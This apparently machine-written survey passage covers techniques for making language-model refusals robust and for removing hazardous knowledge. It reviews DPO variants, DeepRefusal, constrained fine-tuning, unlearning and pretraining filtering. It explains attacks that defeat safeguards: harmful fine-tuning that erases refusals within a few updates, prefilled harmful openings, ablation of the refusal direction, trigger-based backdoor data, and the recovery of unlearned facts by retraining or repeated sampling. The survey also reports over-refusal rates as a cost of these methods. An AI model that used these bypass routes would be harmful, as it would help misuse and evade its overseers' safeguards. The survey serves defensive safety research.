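A positive value means that training made the token less probable. Across token positions 20 to 100 in 200 rejected responses, the value averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. With natural logarithms, this means standard DPO made a typical token in that range about 27 times less probable, and Staged-Competence made it about 8,100 times less probable.

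Even the value for standard DPO is far from zero, which suggests that DPO on clean pairs already affects tokens well past the opening. But lowering the probability of particular tokens does not guarantee a refusal, because the lost probability can go to other harmful wordings, as the squeezing effect illustrates. When Kumar and colleagues fixed a short harmful opening, models trained with standard DPO still gave harmful responses to 34 to 60 percent of requests. Staged-Competence lowered the range to 15 to 29 percent. The judge's input included the fixed opening as well as the continuation, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for recovery examples.

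The average harmful-response rate across three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters fell from 23.5 to 9.9 percent on three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training data. The rate fell most for types of harm that were rare in training. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1 percent of the training requests, it fell from 24.2 to 3.8 percent.

An alternative explanation is that updating the reference weakens the KL penalty, because each stage limits only the distance from the previous one. Under the formula for the RLHF optimum, three rounds with the same reward have the same effect as one round with a third of the $\beta$. Comparisons with partial versions of the method suggest that this is not the main cause. The average rate was about 19 percent with stages and reference updates but random order within each stage, and about 14 percent with harder pairs introduced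 gradually but no reference updates.

MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. Over-refusal stayed below 2 percent on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. All three models started from versions with their refusals removed, which made the method's effect easier to isolate but limits conclusions about ordinary models. On the standard releases, which already refused most harmful requests, safety stayed the same or improved slightly.

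### Rebuilding a suppressed refusal

A model can learn to refuse after many harmful tokens and still rely on a single internal direction to do so. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this dependence in *Beyond Surface Alignment* with a method called DeepRefusal. They find the refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues, then randomly remove it during fine-tuning and train the model to refuse anyway.

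If $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and $h$ is the internal state at some layer and token, the altered state is

$$h' = h - Q\,M\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

where $Q$ and $M$ are random switches, each equal to 1 with probability $p$. The first applies to the whole layer and the second to one token within it. In the earlier example with two-number states, a state of (5, 2) would become (0, 2) when both switches are on. With $p$ = 0.5, this happens in about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token. The training data also include recovery examples with 20 to 25 harmful tokens.

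Xie and colleagues compared several kinds of further training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The table gives harmful-response rates in percent.

| Further training | Direct requests | Harmful opening fixed | Refusal direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 86.8 | 92.5 |
| Ordinary refusals | 0.2 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Recovery examples | 0.6 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| DeepRefusal without recovery examples | 0.0 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
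| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A model can thus recover well from a harmful opening while one internal direction still controls whether it refuses. Conversely, training with that direction removed gave no protection against harmful openings. Resistance to harmful openings and resistance to internal changes are separate properties, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

The results vary between models. The trained Llama-2 model gave harmful responses to 36.9 percent of requests when Xie and colleagues erased the refusal direction calculated from that model, but to none when they erased the one calculated from the original model. DeepRefusal may have moved part of this model's refusal mechanism to a new direction without making it independent of any single direction. On a Mistral model, one way of disguising requests still worked on 73.5 percent of them.

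DeepRefusal barely changed Llama-3's score on MMLU, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 72.4 percent and a conversation score from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Much of the drop in the conversation score also occurred with ordinary refusal training.

Over-refusal depended strongly on $p$. With recovery examples alone, the model refused 20.0 percent of 200 harmless requests chosen to look risky. The chosen setting of 0.5 raised this to 28.5 percent, and removing the direction at every layer and token raised it to 49.5 percent. Xie and colleagues had added 500 examples to the training data to reduce over-refusal before measuring these rates. Ordinary refusal training produced a rate of 39.5 percent, higher than the chosen setting, so deeper training does not always make a model refuse more harmless requests.

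### Searching for rare bad outputs

The methods so far rely on harmful text that someone else supplies. Reinforcement learning could instead use the model's own bad outputs, but they become too rare to provide much training signal. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this problem. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.)

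A model with only two possible responses, one harmful and one harmless, illustrates the slowdown. In a softmax, the expected policy-gradient step lowers the harmful response's logit by an amount proportional to its probability $p$. Once $p$ is small, $1/p$ grows by about the same amount at every step. Reducing $p$ from one in 1,000 to one in a million takes about 1,000 times as many steps as reaching one in 1,000. Real training uses sampled responses, so most steps would contain no harmful response.

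Zhao and colleagues add a second term to the loss for a request:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma_\theta}[\log p_\theta(y)], \qquad \sigma_\theta(y) \propto p_\theta(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second lowers the probability of responses drawn from $\sigma_\theta$, a distribution that favours responses with low rewards. Training treats $\sigma_\theta$ as fixed when calculating each update. The formula for $\sigma_\theta$ resembles the RLHF optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, its reward is 7 lower than every other response's, and $\beta$ is 1. The harmful response then has a probability of about 52 percent under $\sigma_\theta$.

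Sampling from $\sigma_\theta$ exactly is impractical, so a second language model $q$ learns to imitate it, and importance weights correct for the remaining difference. Angell and colleagues use a modified copy of a model in a similar way, but to measure query risk rather than reduce it. Zhao and colleagues train $q$ by minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\sigma_\theta \,\|\, q)$. This divergence is large wherever $\sigma_\theta$ has some probability and $q$ has almost none, so $q$ has to cover many kinds of bad output, whereas minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \sigma_\theta)$ would let it settle on a few.

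Zhao and colleagues first tested the method, called RePULSe, on a very small model limited to two-token outputs, which let them calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. Standard reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and reached a much lower value, with nearly the same average reward. Each RePULSe step needs two sets of samples and takes about twice as long, so they gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. In further experiments, they also report a better balance between average reward and bad outputs, and greater resistance to adversarial requests.

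A two-token test with a word list is far simpler than judging whether a long answer is harmful. The method also depends heavily on the reward model, because $q$ targets answers with low scores. If the reward model scores a harmful answer highly, $q$ will not target it. If it wrongly gives a harmless answer a very low score, training will suppress that answer.

### Deciding before answering

If the opening of a response largely determines the rest, a developer can use the opening for an explicit safety decision instead of trying to spread refusal across every later token. *ShallowDefend* takes this approach and, like SAVeR², has the model reason about safety before it answers. The model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. The method is meant for conversations of several turns, in which a user can spread a harmful request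 over messages that look harmless one by one.

The first version of the reward uses a simple rule instead of a judge model. The researchers know in advance which training conversations are harmful, so the rule can check whether the decision in the last turn is correct. It also requires a reply, because a model could otherwise earn full reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. The length of each turn is limited because the model otherwise wrote long replies to easy early turns and had no tokens left for the difficult last one.

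A second version judges the reply itself, using a harmfulness classifier that takes in the whole conversation and rewards the final reply if it contains no harmful help. This version allows a third decision, to redirect the user safely, since a partly helpful answer can be as safe as a refusal. In harmless conversations, a reply earns the reward only if it helps. Judging whole replies rewards the content of the answer, whereas rewarding refusal phrases would favour a particular opening.

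The table gives the average percentage of safe replies on five multi-turn tests, the over-refusal percentages on XSTest and on a similar set called XSB, and a conversation score out of 10. "Format only" means the model received instructions to write an assessment and a two-way decision but no further training.

| Model and method | Safe replies | XSTest | XSB | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
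| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 6.20 |
| Format only | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 | 5.61 |
| Trained on the decision | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the reply | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 6.08 |
| Format only | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 | 7.33 |
| Trained on the decision | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 7.36 |
| Trained on the reply | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 | 6.96 |

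Asking for a decision helped Qwen considerably even without training, but most of Llama's improvement came from reinforcement learning. Average scores on six general tests changed by less than one percentage point. The main drawback was over-refusal, which at least doubled on XSTest for both models. On XSB, the versions trained on the decision refused more than half of the harmless requests. Training already used an even mix of harmful and harmless conversations to limit over-refusal, so better data balance alone may not remove the problem.

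The averages also obscure Llama's weak results on conversations written by human testers, where it gave safe replies to only 58.5 percent when trained on the decision and 71.1 percent when trained on the reply. It scored 96 percent or more on the other four tests, which used automated conversations.

An explicit decision is easy to check and train, but the reply depends on it, and changing the decision made replies less safe in some of the experiments on overwritten decisions. This defence therefore works best when only the model can write that part of the response. Developers could combine it with recovery training, which prepares the model for cases where the opening has already gone wrong.

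### Why later fine-tuning removes refusals quickly

Developers and users often fine-tune a finished model for a particular task, and this can erase its refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the harmful-response rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, where the loss and gradients were also largest.

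Ren and Sutherland's update rule suggests why so few steps are enough. A training token's logit rises in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. If the aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and a later token 0.9, the first token's logit rises about ten times as much as the later one's.

In the earlier example with three openings, refusal training left the compliant opening A with a probability of 0.0025. Four steps of size 1 towards A raise that probability to about 0.70, so greedy decoding now selects it. The reversal is this fast because the same rule that slows refusal training near its end speeds up training in the opposite direction.

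Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a milder effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 23.4 percent of requests after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and 15.4 percent after fine-tuning on database queries. School mathematics raised the rate to only 3.3 percent. Examples of ordinary tasks nearly always begin with an answer, so they may teach the model to begin with one after other requests too. The effect is not inevitable, since Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed below 3 percent on all three tasks.

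Training on recovery examples offers some protection against later fine-tuning. After Qi and colleagues trained a model on them, it lost less of its safety during harmless fine-tuning than the original model did, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove its refusals.

### A limit on changes to the first tokens

If fine-tuning does most of its damage at the opening, a developer can try to protect those positions and let the rest of the response change. Qi and colleagues propose a fine-tuning loss with a separate constant $\beta_t$ for each token position:

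$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The gradient at each position equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight. If $\rho$ is the training token's current probability divided by its probability under the frozen copy, the weight simplifies to

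$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start, $\rho$ and the weight are both 1, so the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the token gains probability, the weight falls, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall sooner. The next table gives the weight for the three values of $\beta_t$ that Qi and colleagues used.

| $\beta_t$ | Positions | Token 10 times as probable | Token 100 times as probable |
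|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 6 onward | 0.89 | 0.77 |

When $\beta_t$ is very small, the loss is nearly the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. When it is very large, raising a token's probability above the frozen copy's value no longer lowers the loss. Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at every position, where $\beta_t$ sets the strength of each penalty.

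They compared this constrained loss with ordinary fine-tuning on two models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives harmful-response rates in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma-1.1, ordinary | Gemma-1.1, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| A persona that always obeys | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
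| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

For the data with a hidden trigger, the rates are for requests that contain it.

The constrained models still learned most of what the harmless tasks taught. On summaries and database queries, they scored within two points of the ordinary models. The largest loss was in mathematics on Llama-2, where accuracy rose from 25.5 to 37.4 percent with the constraint and to 41.7 percent without it, so the constrained model made about three quarters of the usual gain. On Gemma, the constrained model did as well as the ordinary one.

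Strong limits on only the first five tokens kept most refusals in place, which is further evidence that refusals in these models depend heavily on the opening. But after the fifth token, the constrained loss is close to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so a model trained on harmful answers may still get better at continuing them. Tests that let the model start its own response would not detect this if the response still began with a refusal. Testing the fine-tuned model by starting its responses with harmful openings would measure it.

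The constraint can protect a service in which customers upload data and the provider runs the fine-tuning, because the provider chooses the loss function and can keep the frozen copy for comparison. But anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them with the ordinary loss.

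## Removing the knowledge instead of suppressing the answer

Refusal training makes a harmful answer less probable, while knowledge removal is meant to leave the model without the facts that the answer requires. Suppose the fact is a four-digit code. A model that has learned the code but complies only 0.34 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, would comply about 34 times in 10,000 samples, and most of those responses would give the same correct code. A model that never learned the code could still produce it by chance, but if it gave every possible code equal probability, each would appear about once in 10,000 samples, and nobody could tell from the output which one was right. Searching further down the model's ranking of tokens would not help, because the ranking would contain no information about the code.

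There are two main ways to try to remove harmful knowledge from a model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses knowledge it gained in pretraining. Pretraining data filtering removes the relevant text from the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning takes much less compute because it works on an existing model, whereas filtering requires a new pretraining run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both among its priorities for keeping weapons-related knowledge out of models.

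### How representation misdirection works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and experts removed any too sensitive to publish.

The method is now known as representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It needs a forget set of text on the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. For the forget set, Li and colleagues used biology papers and material from software repositories, and for the retain set they used Wikipedia articles. In the form that Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, give for its two parts, training minimises

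$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal state at one chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ is the original model's state for the same text, and $u$ is a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed throughout. The numbers $c$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the push and the weight of the second term.

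Suppose each state has two numbers, $u$ is (0.6, 0.8), and $c$ is 10, so the target for hazardous text is (6, 8). A hazardous passage starts at (5, 2), which gives a forget loss of 1 + 36 = 37. An update then moves it to (6, 7) and shifts an ordinary passage from (1, 2) to (1, 2.1). The forget loss falls to 1. The retain loss is only 0.01, but $\alpha$ = 100 multiplies it to add 1 to the total loss, which discourages larger shifts in ordinary text. As training continues, the states of all hazardous passages approach the same meaningless target, so the later layers receive little usable information about what each passage says.

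The first version of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT, pushed the state along the difference between the model's states for a description of a novice and a description of an expert, rather than along a random direction. Both versions need to change only three layers. The table gives results for CUT as percentages of correct answers, except for the conversation score, which is out of 10.

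| Measure | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Conversation | 7.33 → 7.20 | 7.65 → 7.11 |

Guessing would give 25 percent on WMDP, so by this measure the method removed nearly all of the targeted knowledge with little loss of other knowledge. Linear probes on the unlearned models' internal states also did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the method had not merely hidden the information. But a probe can detect only information that a model's internal states contain. The weights may still store facts that no longer appear in those states but would after a small change.

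### Hidden or gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should give no clue to which year is correct. Formally,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

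Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly. They divide a set of unrelated facts into five groups of 157 and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Because the facts are unrelated, the model cannot learn the fifth group from the other four, so any accuracy above chance must come from information that was still in the weights.

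The result is reported as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after this training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. On Llama-3-8B, the rate was at least 88 percent for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. This held for the dates of historical events, general subjects from MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. If the original model scored 80 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean the unlearned model scored about 70 percent, whereas guessing would give 25 percent.

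Those figures are for unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent. In one experiment with RMU, Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning until that accuracy fell to 25 percent, and the model still recovered most of the dates.

The results differed for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three methods but stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2 percent after the same training, so those two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

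A low recovery rate would not prove removal either. If a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, training on four groups of facts may not recover the fifth.

Later tests have mostly supported Deeb and Roger's findings. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an evaluation by Łucki and colleagues that found unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning, because both mainly hide knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on the biology part of WMDP, and none prevented a model from relearning the material.

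*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a partial improvement on Zephyr-7B. It compares standard unlearning by negative preference optimization (NPO) with a hardened version. NPO lowers the probability of the forget set relative to the original model. After brief training on the removed subject, the model with standard unlearning answered 63 percent of the biology questions correctly, close to the 65.5 percent that Li and colleagues measured before any unlearning. The hardened version reached 36 percent. Unlike in the split-facts test, the training here used the same subject matter as the questions, so some of the recovery may be new learning.

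### Repeated sampling after unlearning

Recovering hidden facts does not always require further training. Scholten and colleagues had already found that greedy tests can miss text that sampling brings back. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how this risk grows with the number of responses. Their score, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing response among $k$. If a judge marks each response simply as leaking or not, and $c$ of $n$ samples leak, the estimate is

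$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random choice of $k$ samples includes at least one leak. With 2 leaks in 200 samples, it is 0.01 for one response and 0.87 for 128.

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran one of their tests on TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model fine-tuned on all 200, then applied unlearning to 20 of them. They drew 200 samples for each question at temperature 1, without top-p truncation. The last column of the table gives the average score on questions about other authors, which the model should still be able to answer.

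| Model | Leak, 1 response | Leak, 128 responses | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

The second row is the baseline for the others. It shows that a model that had never learned the facts still answered 62 percent of the questions correctly within 128 attempts, because it can guess such things as an author's genre. In another test, a model trained without a certain news article still produced the number of the bus route described in the article in one of 64 samples. A high leak score at large $k$ is therefore not enough to show that knowledge remains. The score should be compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge. By that standard,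 NPO leaves some information behind, while BLUR-NPO leaks slightly less than the model that never learned the facts.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, repeatedly samples the model, adds the leaking responses to the forget set and trains the model again. It nearly eliminates leaks on TOFU, with a leak score far below that of the model that never learned the facts. A model with no information about the answer would sometimes guess it, so a model that almost never gives it has learned to avoid it. This is suppression rather than removal, although it may protect users just as well in practice. On the news benchmark, a version of RULE still had a leak score of 0.68 at 128 responses.

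Average leak rates hide much of the difference between greedy decoding and sampling. NPO leaked on 19.0 percent of the TOFU questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5 percent of sampled responses. The averages are close because questions with safe greedy answers leaked in 10.7 percent of their samples, while the others leaked less often than under greedy decoding, which nearly offset the increase.

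Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested RMU on the biology part of WMDP. When the model wrote free-form answers, leaks were rare at low randomness and increased with the number of samples at high randomness. They also report rising scores on the multiple-choice version, but this is weaker evidence because eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90 percent of the time. The model trained with NPO did not leak on these questions, but only because the training had damaged it so badly that it wrote gibberish.

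### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

If unlearning mostly hides facts, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the biology that WMDP covers. They first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strongest filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42 percent of the main training data and 9.36 percent of the data for a shorter final stage. A more selective version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a trained classifier, which removed only 4.96 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

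A model can score 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest option. Before measuring the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

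The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as models trained with the best post-training methods in the comparison. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal states on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on even harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

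O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run more. They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size and had no instruction training, so the results may not carry over to stronger assistants.

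A filtered model can still use facts that someone else supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model reduced this ability, but no combination they tested withstood both further training and supplied text. A person who already has the right document gains less from the model's help, though a model that can search may find documents that the user could not.

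Developers have begun to filter pretraining data, but few give details. One exception is *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025), in which Anthropic researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and then pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to the chance baseline, with no loss of useful abilities. The change in the raw score may be small. For example, the same relative reduction would lower a score of 40 percent to 35 percent on a test where guessing gives 25 percent.

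Most leading laboratories use at least basic data filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). This filtering does not always target dangerous knowledge. The filters described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covered personal data and sexual content, and the developer deferred filters for specific harms until future models.

### Distillation, localisation and suppression during training

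Distillation is among the other methods that aim for the durability of filtering. It trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a student with random initial weights picked up an unlearned model's useful behaviour but not the knowledge remaining in that model's weights. They also took a model that already had the knowledge and fine-tuned it to imitate one that had never had it, but a few steps of further training could reverse the unlearning. A model can therefore produce the desired outputs while its weights still contain the knowledge, and training a student from random weights avoids this problem.

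The main drawback of distillation is that it requires training a new model. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore also propose starting from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights, which keeps some of what that model learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that the distillation experiments used models with at most 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of adversarial training. Distillation also depends on how well the unlearning worked. If the unlearned model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives, the student can learn to do the same.

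Localisation trains a model on hazardous text but confines what it learns from that text to a small set of weights, which developers later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), hazardous examples update only these weights. On ordinary examples, the model runs with them switched off, so it learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero. One training run can also produce two models, one with these weights and one without, as noted in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), so a developer could offer the complete model only to trusted users.

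The separation is not perfect. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested an earlier form of localisation on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Even after retraining on virology text, removing the chosen weights left the loss 0.182 higher on hazardous biology text and 0.032 higher on general educational text. If the losses use natural logarithms, a typical token became about 17 percent less probable in the hazardous text and 3 percent less probable in the educational text.

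A developer can also train against a subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the main data and, between ordinary training steps, added steps that made the model worse at predicting it. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also raises the loss on the data the model is meant to keep, though this trade-off improved with model size. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to strengthen filtering by training on false biology texts, but found no convincing benefit.

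These differences in relearning speed show that missing information and resistance to retraining are separate properties. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves this with constructed examples in which a model has no information about the excluded data and still recovers in a single training step. Relearning speed depends on both what the weights contain and how training moves them. Deeb and Roger's condition of zero mutual information would therefore rule out hidden facts but would not guarantee that the model relearns them slowly.

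### The overlap with ordinary science

The main objection to removal is that much hazardous knowledge is also useful. Vaccine researchers need virology, and people who defend computer networks need to know how attacks work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, and they did not apply their method to chemistry because they were unsure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Their unlearned Zephyr model did well on college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

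*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to hazardous and ordinary knowledge sharing internal features, which RMU disturbs indiscriminately. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) describes evidence that damaging these shared features also makes the hidden knowledge easier to recover. Orgad and colleagues found a similar overlap in their pruning experiments, where the weights behind trivia facts also supported other abilities.

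Filtering out specialised facts need not weaken a model's other abilities, because those facts come from a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues discarded more than 8 percent of their documents without observing any loss in unrelated abilities, and their classifier kept nearly half of the documents in the final stage that the word list alone would have removed. But this mainly shows that little is lost outside the filtered field. Their test of ordinary biology left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with WMDP, and a researcher would be most likely to notice the loss in those subjects.

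Removal therefore does the least harm to a model's other abilities when the subject has clear boundaries and few everyday uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering training data works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to answer a technical question, but can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without them. They cite two studies in which filtering toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training.

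Access rules can limit what legitimate users lose. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original. With a filtered model, a provider could instead let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material, making its ability to use supplied facts an advantage. Either arrangement requires someone to decide which knowledge to restrict. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, warns that a government or company could use the same filters to remove historical events or political views.

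It is also unclear whether filtering will work as well on the largest models. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced ability in the removed subject more as models grew. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that larger models may need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. They might also work out dangerous facts from harmless documents that no filter would remove.
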